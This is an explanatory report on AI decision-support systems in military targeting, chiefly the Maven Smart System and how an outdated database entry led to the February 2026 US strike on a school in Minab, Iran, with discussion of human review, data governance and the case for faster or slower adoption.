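# Data governance and institutional readiness for AI in military decision-making

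## What AI does in military decisions and what has to be in place around it

An AI decision-support system is software that uses AI to gather, sort or rank information, or to recommend actions, for a person who then decides. Armed forces use such systems for supply, maintenance, forecasting and wargaming, and also for choosing what to attack, where mistakes are most serious. *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) traces decision-support software back to the 1970s, when it ran on elaborate decision trees; current systems learn patterns from large volumes of data. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting* (Blanchard and Bruun, 2025) sorts the output into description, prediction and recommendation. For example, software can flag vehicles in a drone video, forecast where enemy troops will move, or propose a course of action against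 them.

An autonomous weapon, once a person has activated it, identifies, selects and attacks targets with no further human intervention. According to *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026), a position paper from the International Committee of the Red Cross, armed forces already use such weapons against missiles, radars and warships, generally in places without civilians and often under human supervision. Autonomous weapons don't necessarily use AI, since some definitions include landmines.

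The difference matters most when something goes wrong. If an autonomous weapon mistakes a bus for a troop carrier, the mistake leads straight to an attack, whereas the same mistake by a decision-support system harms nobody until a person acts on it. That person is the safeguard, and most of what follows concerns whether that safeguard works. But Blanchard and Bruun point out that autonomous weapons operate only during a mission, while decision-support systems also shape the earlier work of finding and listing targets. An error can therefore enter months before anyone approves a strike.

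### The Maven Smart System

The Pentagon (the US Department of Defense, which since September 2025 also calls itself the Department of War) runs the Maven Smart System ("Maven" below), the largest publicly described system of this kind. The software platform grew out of Project Maven, which began in 2017 as an effort to label drone footage automatically. Google, an early partner, withdrew in 2018 after its employees protested, and Palantir, a data-integration company, replaced it.

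Most of the public detail about Maven comes from CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an analysis by a Washington think tank that draws partly on unpublished Palantir documents. Maven combines drone video, satellite and radar images, intercepted signals, documents and the positions of friendly forces on a single map. In 2024, it drew on 179 data sources at Central Command, the US headquarters for the Middle East. Palantir lists six baseline functions: battlespace management, target management, AI-enabled planning and execution, computer-vision detection, help with the rules on sharing intelligence with allies, and generative AI. The generative AI function uses a large language model, the technology behind chatbots, to let users ask the system questions in ordinary English.

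Maven's users include the Joint Staff, the combatant commands (the headquarters that run US operations in each region) and intelligence agencies. NATO bought its own version in March 2025, according to the defence publisher Janes. *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026) quotes a senior Pentagon official who put the number of US users at about 50,000 in January 2026 and over 100,000 by September. The US air campaign against Iran began between those dates, on 28 February. A March 2026 memo ordered the Pentagon to make Maven a program of record, meaning a formally approved programme with its own place in the budget.

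In exercises in 2023 and 2024, a US Army corps used Maven and roughly 20 people to match the performance of the best-regarded targeting cell of the Iraq war, which had more than 2,000. In the first 24 hours of the Iran campaign, US forces struck more than 1,000 targets with Maven's help. These figures measure output, though. CSIS also writes that Maven speeds up targeting without any loss of analytical rigour, but it gives no error rates, so the claim is hard to assess.

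### From a sensor to a strike

The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Publication 3-60* (2018), which sets out US doctrine, divides targeting into six phases, from the commander's objectives to an assessment after the attack. Following one item of information through the process makes it easier to see who does what. Suppose the item concerns a two-storey building inside a walled compound.

Armed forces collect far more satellite images, drone video and intercepted messages than people can review. Maxar, a commercial satellite firm, told CSIS in 2022 that one analyst would need 85 years to review a single day of its imagery. So computer-vision models first find, count and label objects in the images, and an analyst then confirms or rejects the labels.

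An image often doesn't show what a building is used for, since a barracks and a clinic can have identical roofs. Staff look up the building's function in a database entry, which also gives its location and the evidence for both. The combatant commands keep databases of targets in their regions, tied to their war plans. An authoritative database is the one an organisation treats as its official record on a matter. People have to write and revise the entries, because the software only stores and retrieves them. If nobody has revised an entry for ten years, the software will retrieve the ten-year-old version.

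Maven then shows the detection and the record together on one screen. Tom's Hardware's *Pentagon formalizes Palantir's Maven AI as a core military system* describes yellow outlines around potential targets and blue ones around friendly forces and no-strike zones. Drew Cukor, the founding director of Project Maven, has said that staff used to spend 97 percent of their time gathering data and 3 percent analysing it, so one screen is a large improvement. But this morning's image and an old database entry can look equally reliable on a map unless the display also gives their provenance, meaning where each piece of data came from, when, and what anyone has done to it since.

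Somebody now proposes the building as a target. Target development is the staff work that turns information about a place or person into a proposed target with coordinates, evidence and legal checks. Maven plays a large part in this work. According to Klare (2026), in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, commanders can have it list targets by type, rank them by strategic importance, and compare the available aircraft or missiles by distance, fuel and time to strike. People still have to explain how targeting the building would serve the commander's objectives. Intelligence staff validate the analysis, and a civil affairs team advises on civilians and protected sites nearby. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's manual for this work, *CJCSI 3370.01B* (2016), sets out basic, intermediate and advanced levels of development and a separate step for vetting targets. Aftergood (2016), in *Joint Chiefs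 Urge "Due Diligence" in Targeting the Enemy*, highlights the manual's warning, printed in bold, that failures of diligence at this stage can, in extreme cases, do strategic damage to the United States and its allies.

A military lawyer, the staff judge advocate, advises on whether the attack would comply with the law of armed conflict and the force's own rules of engagement. Some states use software to estimate how many civilians an attack would kill, and commanders treat the estimate as one input among several. The commander makes the final decision but usually works from the same file as the lawyer, so if the entry wrongly lists the building as a barracks, the legal advice will be based on the same error.

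The commander or a delegated officer then approves the target. In the Pentagon's public demonstrations of Maven, a user picks a detected target, chooses a weapon and orders the strike without leaving the screen. Palantir says its software makes no lethal decisions and that humans select and approve targets, according to *Pentagon to Use Palantir AI as Core Military System* (2026), a Reuters report reprinted by Newsmax. How much is left for the human to do depends on how a force sets up the system. In *Palantir streamlining software and personnel role towards automated targeting*, Rozouvan recounts a Palantir representative's example in which the platform sent a message over Link 16, a military data link, directly to an aircraft's fire-control computer, and the pilot only had to confirm by releasing the missile. This still counts as decision support, but the pilot's confirmation is the only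 step separating it from an autonomous weapon.

After the strike, drones and satellites show the damage, and Maven can process the damage reports and produce a new list of targets within minutes. This assessment establishes whether the attack had its intended effect, but not whether the building should have been on the target list.

US forces struck 13,000 targets in the first 38 days of the Iran campaign, an average of about 340 a day. That rate doesn't measure how long staff spent considering each target, because many of the targets may have had files long before the war. Under US doctrine, all but unanticipated targets should come from deliberate targeting, in which staff develop and schedule targets in advance. Early preparation gives staff time to check a file, but it also leaves time for the file to go out of date.

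### The duty to verify

The law of armed conflict permits attacks only on military objectives, fighters, and civilians while they take a direct part in the fighting. Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, requires those who plan or decide on an attack to do everything feasible to verify that its target is neither a civilian nor a civilian object. By April 2010, 169 states had agreed to be bound by the protocol, according to the ICRC's *Protocols Additional to the Geneva Conventions of 12 August 1949* (2010). Around 2001, the international lawyer Pocar listed the United States and Iran among the states that had not ratified it. In the ICRC's view, the duty to verify targets still binds both countries because it is also customary law, which applies to states whatever treaties they have joined.

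Much depends on how "feasible" is interpreted. When Algeria joined the protocol, it declared that the word means feasible given the circumstances and the information and means available at the time, according to the text in the World Intellectual Property Organization's treaty collection. On that reading, the law doesn't require certainty, and a commander who checked properly but was still wrong may not have broken the law. But better means arguably raise the standard, since a force that can retrieve last week's image of a building in seconds has less excuse for relying on an old one.

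The ICRC's *Submission to the United Nations Secretary-General on Artificial Intelligence* says that a human, rather than software, must determine whether an attack is lawful, using all the information reasonably available and not just the system's output. It warns that someone who attacks solely on the basis of that output becomes a "human rubber stamp".

Human review of an AI recommendation can be nominal or substantive, and a signed form does not show which kind took place. In *nominal review*, a person formally approves the recommendation but could not, in practice, have changed the outcome. In *substantive review*, the reviewers have the evidence, time, skill and authority to reject a recommendation, and a measured record of catching errors. The last condition is deliberately demanding because an officer may feel in full control and still miss most of the mistakes put in front of her,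 partly through automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking or to miss what the machine did not flag.

### Four kinds of preparation

Better AI models can reduce some targeting errors, but they don't correct outdated records. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a staff works through 1,000 proposed targets. The image model mislabels 50 of them, and outdated records make another 20 civilian buildings look military. A much better model cuts the mislabelled cases from 50 to 10. Total errors fall from 70 to 30, a worthwhile improvement. But the 20 errors from outdated records remain, because a model that reads a wrong record correctly still gives a wrong answer. They now make up two thirds of the total.

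*Integrators at war* (Müller, Chiodo and Sienknecht, 2026) describes a real case from outside targeting. Senior US officials used the messaging app Signal to discuss a coming attack in Yemen, and a journalist received every message. One official's phone had stored the journalist's number under a colleague's name after an automatic contact suggestion, and the process had no step to catch the error. The leak involved no hacking or failure of encryption.

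A good enough system might detect and flag a conflict between an old record and a new image, and armed forces should want that. Even then, somebody has to have collected the new image, somebody must have the job of correcting the entry, and somebody needs the power to put the target on hold in the meantime. These arrangements among people fall into four kinds.

The first is data governance, which means the rules, roles and routines that determine who owns data, who may change it, how it is checked and when it expires. Without them, an entry can stay wrong for years because correcting it is nobody's job. In the US strike on a school in Minab, Iran, on 28 February 2026, intelligence maps reportedly did not show that a former part of a military base had become a school.

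Testing and records both show how a system performs outside a laboratory. In operational testing, the system's real users try it with real data under working conditions. This testing has to be repeated because of drift, the loss of accuracy when the world or the incoming data changes after a system was built and tested. Drift is worse in war than in most fields because the enemy changes its behaviour on purpose. The parts of the system change too. Maven's language model has been Anthropic's Claude, which the Pentagon ordered its suppliers to remove in 2026 after a dispute over terms of use, so users may find a different model behind the same interface. An audit trail stores inputs, software versions, outputs and human actions so that investigators can reconstruct a decision and establish which model and data were behind a given strike.

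CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, recommends that operators involved in lethal operations pass exams for a formal qualification, and that units using AI systems go through regular certification. To prepare for this, operators have to learn how to use the system and also where it tends to fail, for instance in settings unlike its training data or in predictions of what an enemy will do.

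Finally, some offices have the power to stop a system or delay its use. CSET proposes a "responsible AI officer" in military units, who would report mishaps to a higher authority much as safety officers do now. The power to report a fault is weaker than the power to halt a system, and different offices may hold them. The March 2026 memo moved oversight of Maven from the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency to the Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office and gave future contracting to the Army. Cameron Stanley, who heads the Chief Digital and AI Office, is also one of Maven's most prominent public advocates.

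## The Minab school strike: how an outdated record reached a target list

On the morning of 28 February 2026, the first day of the US and Israeli air campaign against Iran, US Tomahawk cruise missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, a city in southern Iran. The school stood beside a naval base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, Iran's most powerful armed force, and the two had once shared a compound. *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school*, a Bloomberg investigation that ran in the Los Angeles Times, calls the strike the deadliest American targeting error of the century by child casualties.

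Counts of the dead differ, mainly over the number of children. *US strike likely hit a school in Iran due to outdated intelligence*, by Cohen, Bordeaux and Mezzofiore, cites Iranian state media for a toll of 168 children and 14 teachers. *USIR260228a* (2026), a civilian harm record from the monitoring group Airwars, lists at least 157 dead, the vast majority of them children, and at least 95 wounded. Bloomberg gives more than 150 dead, including at least 123 children. Mehr News Agency's *اعتراف آمریکاییها به قتلعام کودکان میناب* reports that Representative Massie, a Republican, gave a total of 156: 120 pupils, 26 teachers, seven parents trying to get their children out, a school driver, a pharmacy technician and a teacher's unborn child. The Iranian count of teachers is lower than Massie's.

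### What outsiders can check

The physical evidence is fairly strong. Just Security, a law and policy journal, describes video of a Tomahawk striking the neighbouring naval facility that day. The investigative group Bellingcat matched the video to the location. Experts found missile fragments consistent with a Tomahawk, and the United States is the only country in the war known to operate them. Satellite images show the site changing over the years, and the school had a public website. Accounts differ on the number of missiles. Bloomberg reports that two hit the building and its grounds, while Just Security describes a likely third nearby.

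What happened inside the US military is much harder to establish, because the Pentagon has not published its investigation and the public account of databases, warnings and staff behaviour rests almost entirely on anonymous officials. On 11 March, The New York Times (2026) reported a preliminary finding of US responsibility, and Ali and Stewart (2026), in *US may have struck Iranian girls' school after using outdated targeting data*, reported much the same for Reuters. A US official and another person familiar with the targeting then confirmed the finding to the Washington Post, in a story carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). The agreement among outlets is some reassurance, but readers can't tell how many sources they shared.

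### The chain of missed checks

Images from 2013 show the school and the base inside one perimeter, and images from 2016 show a fence between them and a separate entrance for the school, according to Harici's *Senior US military officers ignored system alerts on obsolete targets* (2026), which summarises a CNN report. Bloomberg's analysis of commercial images found that the walls and entrances were finished by about 2017. The Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) maintains the US database of potential targets, according to Newswav's *Old intelligence and AI*. Officials say the site's classification as a Revolutionary Guard facility was not corrected. The simplest check would have been an expiry date on each entry. If nobody had confirmed the building's function for, say, two years, the entry would have stopped being a valid basis for a strike until somebody checked again.

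By 2018 the site's new use as a school was visible from above. Bloomberg describes an image from that year showing brightly painted walls, a soccer pitch, assembly rows and play markings on the ground. KTNV's *Outdated intelligence blamed for US missile strike that killed 165* reports that the murals were mainly blue and pink, that a watchtower had been removed, and that online maps clearly labelled the school. An analyst could have found the mistake by looking up the location on a public map.

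The military may have had a good enough picture of the building. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* cites a New York Times report that the imagery used was seven years old, which would date it to about 2019. If that is right, the image was probably recent enough to show the pitch and the painted walls. CNN's sources describe information more than ten years old, which is consistent with the Times report if the written classification was older than the image. The Decoder also says that the building went through several reviews without anyone updating the database. If these accounts are right, the reviews lacked a step requiring a reviewer to identify the building's current use from the image before seeing the old classification.

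According to officials cited by Bloomberg, one analyst detected changes as early as 2019, seven years before the war, and logged remarks about them in a digital tool. That tool was not connected to the main military intelligence database, which is the authoritative one for targeting, so people who developed targets from the database had no reason to see the remarks. The analyst had no dependable way to get the correction into the record. An automatic link between the two systems could have kept the outdated record from reaching the target list. So could a simpler rule requiring anyone who spots a change to send it to the owner of the entry, who must accept or reject it by a deadline.

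The next chance to correct the record came in the rush before the campaign. *知情人士：美袭击伊朗女校因指挥官忽视情报过时警告* (袁, 2026), a report by China's state news agency Xinhua on CNN's findings, describes Pentagon leaders pressing junior officers to supply targets quickly. Analysts had thousands of entries to update and began with missile launchers, aircraft and other mobile targets that posed the most immediate danger to US forces. They left fixed sites for later and didn't get through them all.

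That order makes some sense, because a launcher can move overnight and make its recorded location useless, whereas a building stays put. But a building's use can change, and an error about its use is more likely to lead to a strike on a room full of civilians. A brief look at each fixed site might also have been feasible. Suppose, with invented numbers, that checking each of 3,000 fixed sites against a recent image and a public map took ten minutes. The work would take 500 hours, or a little over three eight-hour days for 20 analysts. Such a check wouldn't properly validate a target, but it could be enough to spot signs that a building's use had changed, such as a playground.

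According to CNN's sources, two databases contained warnings that the information on Iranian targets needed updating before use. The Modernized Integrated Database (MIDB) dates from the 1980s and depends heavily on manual entry. Its intended replacement, the Machine-assisted Analytic Rapid-repository System (MARS), is years behind schedule. A target could be added to a strike list only with a senior officer's approval, and senior commanders approved the targets despite the warnings. A hard stop would have been a stronger check than a warning. The software would have refused to add an expired entry until a named officer recorded a fresh review or a reason for going without one. A hard stop with an override might still have failed under that much pressure, but it would have forced somebody to consider this particular building instead of approving a whole category.

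The entry then went into Maven with other potential targets, and the site became one of the recommended targets for the first day. In earlier conflicts, staff had spent hours listing proposed targets and assessing how each one served the operation's objectives. Maven did much of that work in several minutes, according to people involved in the Pentagon's review. Staff could have used the time saved to check the files, but nothing in the public accounts suggests that they did, and the order for an overwhelming first day made such checks less likely.

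No civilian harm mitigation team reviewed the site. These teams map where civilians are, advise on lower-risk options and study harm after strikes. Central Command's team had shrunk from ten people to one after cuts by Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, and commanders had also decided not to involve the team in planning. Such reviews were routine in recent years but never mandatory. Human Rights Watch's *Iran US school attack findings show need for reform accountability* (2026) lists teams that advise on the civilian environment among the improvements US forces had made to their targeting.

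The officials Bloomberg cited couldn't say whether a review would have raised questions about Minab. A review would at least have given the staff a second way to find the school, because a map of civilian life around the base doesn't depend on the target's own entry. It might also have affected the timing. The first strikes in the area came at roughly 10:45 on a Saturday, the start of the Iranian working week. Planners who knew of a school next to the base could have attacked the base at night.

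Lawyers, operational commanders and launch crews traditionally come near the end of the targeting process, and there is little public information about what they saw in this case. An image from December 2025 showed dozens of children playing in the schoolyard. Even at this late stage, a rule requiring someone who did not build the target file to examine a recent image before any fixed target goes forward would have had a good chance of catching the error.

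### Were the warnings ignored, or did staff expect Maven to raise them?

CNN's three sources and Bloomberg's officials describe different human failures. CNN's sources say that the need to re-verify old targets was known, and that senior commanders bypassed the warnings for "expediency", in a rush to provide targets at the start of the war (Cohen, *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*). Bloomberg's officials say that some Central Command personnel relied too heavily on Maven, expecting it to flag stale information or inconsistencies. The officials could not explain where that expectation came from.

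Both accounts can be true. An officer who signs a target list may have seen a warning that the staff member who prepared the file never saw. The accounts may also concern different software. *US officers ignored intelligence alerts before fatal school strike in Iran* (Aydogan, 2026) places the alerts in the Pentagon's target-development platform, Harici places them in the database behind it, and Common Dreams describes messages telling senior officials that the intelligence needed vetting again. All three summarise the same CNN report. If the warning was in MIDB but did not appear in Maven, a user could easily have taken its absence to mean that somebody had checked the record. If it did appear in Maven, the account based on misplaced expectations is much harder to believe.

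The remedy depends on which of these happened, and nobody has made that public. Commanders who knowingly ignore a warning need a rule they cannot bypass unnoticed. If staff never see the warning, they need a display that shows the age of each record and a clear statement of what the software does not check. Fixing only the display would not stop commanders from ignoring warnings.

A Palantir spokesperson told Bloomberg that the company is not responsible for the data in Maven or for spotting flawed intelligence, and that nothing points to a failure of its software. Two people familiar with the company's Pentagon contracts agreed that the government keeps primary responsibility for the quality of the data, but added that users of such tools often develop working assumptions that differ from the contract. Palantir has a commercial interest in denying blame, and officials at Central Command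 have an interest in sharing it with a supplier. The contracts do seem to give the government primary responsibility, but it is unclear whether anybody had told the operators that checking the age of the data was still their job. After the strike, Palantir added a function that looks for such inconsistencies, which suggests that the check was technically possible.

Klare, writing for the Arms Control Association, called AI's role in the strike unclear. Bloomberg's later reporting clarifies some of this, mostly how people used Maven. It does not establish that Maven's own ranking put the site on the first day's list, because commanders had already made the Revolutionary Guard's naval division a priority.

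### The investigation and the US position

Some Pentagon personnel knew within hours that the United States was responsible, according to Bloomberg. Within a week, the military had completed the first two stages of its battle damage assessment, which cover basic questions such as whether a strike hit its intended target. Michigan Public (2026) reported in March that a formal investigation had begun, with interviews of everyone from planners to those who carried out the strike. An officer from outside Central Command led the investigation and submitted findings to the command in April. On 19 May, Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, said the investigation was "coming to an end" (Bloomberg Government, *Iranian Girls School Investigation Near End, Centcom Chief Says*, 2026).

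By early July, analysts had not begun a third stage of damage assessment, in which they, typically from the DIA, review all the relevant imagery and intelligence. Cohen's sources call that unprecedented for a noteworthy strike. A US official replied that the independent investigation was meant to replace the third stage, and that the delay after April came from the need to look further into failures that went back years. That is a reasonable explanation for some of the delay, since the analyst's remark dates from 2019, but a less convincing reason for restricting what investigators had already learned. One source said Central Command had "locked down" the interview material so that only a handful of officers could read it, while US commanders were still launching strikes against Iran and could have used the lessons.

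In October, The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* said that advisers to Hegseth planned to hold the report until after the midterms at the earliest, although nobody had made a final decision on timing. No news of its release had appeared by early December. A provision in the House defence bill would require the Pentagon to give the final report to the House Armed Services Committee within 30 days of its completion, but the 30 days would not start while the Pentagon maintained that the investigation was ongoing.

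The United States has neither publicly accepted responsibility nor given a consistent alternative explanation. According to Airwars, by June it had said only that the attack "correlated" with US strikes on the neighbouring base. Cooper told Congress that the school was on an active Revolutionary Guard missile base, according to Yeniçağ's *ABD'nin İran'daki okul katliamında istihbarat raporları görmezden gelinmiş*. That description is hard to reconcile with images of a separate entrance and a dividing wall. President Trump first suggested that Iran was to blame. In July he conceded that old intelligence or a US mistake was possible, but doubted that anybody could ever say what had happened. The White House maintains that the United States does not target civilians.

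That answer addresses intent, whereas the United Nations' fact-finding mission on Iran focused on verification. It concluded that the United States had breached its duty to verify the target and that the breach "went beyond negligence". It found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime, an indiscriminate attack that killed or injured civilians. It made the same finding about a second strike, in Lamerd, which killed 22 people. Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery* notes that the mission's report is not binding. White House spokeswoman Anna Kelly dismissed the report, saying that the UN Human Rights Council had "accomplished nothing for human rights", as quoted in Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike*.

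The dispute over Maven also affects this legal question. Staff who mistakenly believed that software had checked a record look careless. Commanders who knew the records were years out of date and could have checked them are in a worse position, because they accepted a known risk of hitting civilians. CNN's account, if accurate, therefore supports the mission's phrase better than Bloomberg's does.

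### Belgrade, 1999

US forces had made a related mistake 27 years earlier without any AI decision-support system. On 7 May 1999, during NATO's air campaign against Yugoslavia, an American B-2 bomber hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade with satellite-guided bombs and killed three people. George Tenet, then director of central intelligence, gave the official US account to the House intelligence committee that July.

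The intended target was the headquarters of a Yugoslav arms procurement agency a few hundred metres away. CIA officers had its street address but not its exact position, so they estimated the position from the numbering of buildings on nearby streets, which led them to the embassy. Tenet called this method wholly unsuitable for precision targeting. Later reviews should have caught the error, but none of the military or intelligence databases used to validate targets had the embassy's correct location. China had moved its embassy in 1996, and a US government map from 1997 still showed it at the old site. An intelligence officer doubted that the building was the right one and told colleagues, but the attack went ahead. China has never accepted that the bombing was an accident.

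In Belgrade, the staff put a valid target in the wrong place, while in Minab they had the right place but an outdated description of it. Belgrade was also harder for a reviewer to catch, since Tenet said that satellite images showed no flags or other markings to identify an embassy, whereas the evidence at Minab was visible in the paint on the walls. In each case, though, the reviews relied on records that all had the same gap, and a person with better information could not get it to someone who would act on it. Adding reviewers would not have helped much in either case if they had all consulted the same records.

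Tenet explained the Belgrade error in an open hearing 76 days after the bombing, but more than nine months after the Minab strike, there was still no official public explanation.

### What AI contributed

On the public evidence, the false belief that the school was a military facility came not from AI but from an entry that people wrote and then failed to correct for several years before the war began. No source reports that an image-recognition model mistook the school for a barracks, or that a language model invented a fact about it. The Belgrade case makes it quite plausible that the same record could have led to the same strike without Maven.

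AI probably did make the error more likely to survive. It let a staff prepare far more targets in the time available, and a longer list contains more bad records unless checking grows too, even if the software makes no mistakes of its own. At the invented rate from the earlier example, 20 outdated records in every 1,000 targets, a staff that can prepare 100 targets before a deadline will list about two outdated records, and a staff that can prepare 1,000 will list about 20.

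The speed came partly from the political order for an overwhelming first day, and a larger staff without Maven might have been just as rushed, so AI shouldn't carry most of the blame. But commanders can only demand what their staff can deliver, and without Maven they would have needed many more people, some of whom might have looked at the building. If Bloomberg's officials are right, Maven also gave some users a reason not to look, which is a form of automation bias. How much that matters depends on what those users had on their screens, especially whether Maven displayed the age of the Minab record.

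## Choosing which decisions AI may support, and whether to adopt before preparations are finished

Before an armed force cleans up its data or trains anybody, it should write down which decision the software will support. "Help with targeting" is too vague to prepare for. A useful description includes the decision, the person who makes it, what harm a mistake would do, whether anyone could undo it, how much time there is, and how staff would do the work if the software failed.

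The entry should describe a use rather than a product. Maven has at least six functions, so approving Maven as a whole does little to establish which uses are acceptable. The user matters too. A language model that summarises reports may suit a trained intelligence officer but, as CSET's *AI for Military Decision Making* points out, would be a bad choice for a senior commander who lacks the background to notice errors and omissions.

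Entries for three uses might look like this:

| | Maintenance forecast | Comparison of plans | Target nomination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision | Whether a mechanic inspects a truck's gearbox early | Which plan a commander develops further | Whether staff propose a building as a target |
| Cost of an error | A wasted inspection or a breakdown | A worse plan, possibly with soldiers' deaths | Civilian deaths |
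| Can anyone undo it? | Usually, at the next inspection | Mostly, until units move | Only until the weapon is released |
| Time available | Days or weeks | Hours or days | Months for a fixed site, minutes for a launcher |
| Fallback without AI | Fixed service intervals | Staff compare the plans by hand | Analysts build fewer files by hand |

### How the preparation grows with the harm

The maintenance forecast needs the least preparation because its mistakes do little harm and mechanics soon find them. Suppose, with invented numbers, that software covering 200 trucks flags 30 gearboxes a month, and mechanics find faults in 10. Checking the 20 false alarms takes two hours each, or 40 hours in total, and the unit avoids perhaps 10 breakdowns. Within a few months, the unit can tell roughly whether the forecast is useful. The unit needs repair records that match the right vehicles, a mechanic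 who can overrule the software, and the old service schedule to fall back on.

This changes if the unit uses the same forecast to skip inspections, particularly on helicopters. Nobody would see a missed fault until the part failed, which could kill the crew. The harm depends on what people do with the output, so a force can't classify a use by the type of software alone.

Comparing plans requires estimates of distance, fuel and loading times, which software can calculate well from physics and records of the force's own equipment. It also requires predicting the enemy's reaction, which nobody can do well. CSET recommends extra scrutiny for predictions of human behaviour, and notes that even the weather can be predicted reliably only about a week ahead. *Not Oracles of the Battlefield* (Probasco, Burtell and colleagues, 2024) cites research showing that few older military models not based on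 physics were ever adequately validated. An earlier CSET paper warns that applying AI to the wrong kind of problem could give leaders bad information and lead to unintended escalation.

Suppose planning software estimates that plan A needs nine hours of travel and plan B twelve, and that plan A has a 70 percent chance of success. A staff officer can check the travel times against a map but has nothing to check the chance of success against. The commander will also see only how the chosen plan turned out, so even years of use may not show whether the software's comparisons were sound. A sensible rule would allow the travel times and exclude the chance of success, or at least require staff to write their own estimate before they see the software's.

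Even the physical calculations need good records. *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026) examines the 72-hour US process for assigning aircraft to targets. Software might find two available F-35s and two pilots for a strike with a particular missile, but without records of the pilots' qualifications, somebody would still have to ask the squadron. The paper estimates that a system not yet built would cut one scheduling stage from 12–18 hours to a few hours, with experienced people still choosing the weapons.

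Target nomination needs the most preparation. The force needs a current record of the targeted building, test results from the region, an audit trail, reviewers who have shown they catch errors, and an officer who can halt the system. Feedback is also poor, because a strike on the wrong building can count as a success if the bomb hits where it was aimed.

Militaries could use much the same technology more safely by having it search an existing target list for signs of civilian use, such as a playground, instead of adding buildings to the list. A false alarm might take an analyst ten minutes to check. A miss would leave the list no worse than before, provided that staff don't treat the absence of a flag as clearance, which is roughly what some officials say happened with Maven before the Minab strike.

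Written limits work better when the equipment helps to enforce them. CSET cites the US Navy's Close-in Weapons System, a gun that defends ships at short range. It can fire automatically, but crews enable that setting only under strict conditions and according to a fixed protocol.

### The case for speed

Hegseth wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment" in an AI strategy that the Department of War (2026) sent to its senior leaders on 9 January, seven weeks before the Iran campaign. The strategy does not define alignment, which usually means how closely a system's behaviour matches the intentions of the people responsible for it.

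One reason to adopt AI before preparations are finished is competition. Hegseth describes military AI as a race in which commercial models improve so quickly that a force using last year's model is already behind. Annett (2026), in *Decision-Based Artificial Intelligence and the Strategic Reordering of Military Power*, similarly argues that acting at AI's tempo brings more advantage than waiting for international norms. But she also wants designers to build legal and ethical limits into the software and the command process from the start, so her argument only partly supports Hegseth's.

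He also expects people to learn by using the systems. Under the strategy, operators try new tools in the field, report problems within days, and receive updates faster than an enemy can adapt. This is a serious argument, since a laboratory can't reproduce jamming, deception or an exhausted staff.

The strategy orders the Chief Digital and AI Office to arrange for new models to reach users within 30 days of their public release, and buyers must treat that ability as a primary criterion. A monthly Barrier Removal Board can waive requirements that come from policy rather than from an act of Congress. Other orders open up the Pentagon's data. Hegseth said in a speech that month that the Pentagon would now treat barriers to testing, contracting and data sharing as "operational risks" (Lopez, *War Department 'SWAT Team' Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*). The public strategy calls for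 measures of deployment speed, usage and mission impact, but not specifically for error rates.

Hegseth says less about the harm delay does to US forces, but it may be the best reason to adopt AI before preparations are finished. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a tool for spotting rocket launchers would save two soldiers a month and that full testing would take six more months. Waiting would then mean 12 deaths. If fielding the tool untested carries a 20 percent chance of a fault that kills 30 people before somebody turns it off, the expected number of deaths is six, and the commander should field it now. At a 50 percent chance, the expected number is 15, and the commander should wait. Skipping this calculation doesn't avoid the risk, because soldiers also die during the delay. The existing process isn't safe either. Besides the Belgrade bombing, Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco mention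 the 2015 US airstrike on a hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan.

Nobody knows how likely a fault is in a system they haven't tested. Adopting it early may also save soldiers but kill civilians, and a commander who counts only his own soldiers' lives will field it too soon.

### What the speed and staffing figures measure

Most of the published gains come from Maven. CSIS calls the 1,000 targets struck in the first 24 hours of the Iran campaign a tenfold increase on what was possible before the system existed. War on the Rocks' *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* describes the same pace as more than double that of the opening phase of the 2003 invasion of Iraq. The two comparisons are hard to reconcile, because if the pace just over doubled, US forces were already hitting several hundred targets a day in 2003, long before Maven. CSIS may be assuming a staff of equal size, but the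 size of the gain still depends heavily on the baseline.

*Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024), a CSET study of how the 18th Airborne Corps developed Maven, compares roughly 20 people using the system with the 2003 targeting cell of more than 2,000. Probasco's team interviewed soldiers, officials and contractors between June 2023 and February 2024 and watched one development exercise. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco date the result to 2022, earlier than some other accounts, and simplify it to 20 people doing the work of 2,000.

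That shorter version is a bit too generous, because it compares an exercise with a war and it isn't clear that both headcounts cover the same jobs. Company engineers worked alongside the soldiers during the exercises, and the study doesn't report whether the 20 include them. It also doesn't report how performance was measured or how many wrong targets either cell produced. Even a ratio of 20 to 500 would be an enormous saving, so the uncertainty matters more for the claim about accuracy than for the claim about staffing.

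According to Probasco, Army leaders hope that Maven will let firing units make 1,000 good decisions an hour, including decisions to reject a target. If a cell of 20 made all of these decisions alone, each person would have 72 seconds per decision, or 36 seconds if two people reviewed every case. That may be enough to confirm a tank in an open field, but hardly enough to establish what is happening inside a building. In AFCEA's *18th Airborne Corps’ 'Tricky' AI Journey*, the corps's deputy commander, Brigadier General John Cogbill, gives Maven a "C" and lists data governance and a data-literate workforce among the things the corps still needed to build.

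### The case for preparing first

*Rethinking Technological Readiness in the Era of AI Uncertainty* (Browne and Bailey, 2025) proposes that an AI system pass five gates before full deployment, covering alignment, test evidence that justifies confidence, governance, data, and the readiness of its users. The Pentagon already grades new technology on a nine-level readiness scale, but that scale suits hardware better. A target-recognition model can earn a high grade by doing well in a field demonstration and still fail in fog or against unfamiliar camouflage. Browne and Bailey accept that a proper assessment may need thousands of simulated missions and will slow deployment, but they think the consequences of failure in combat justify the delay.

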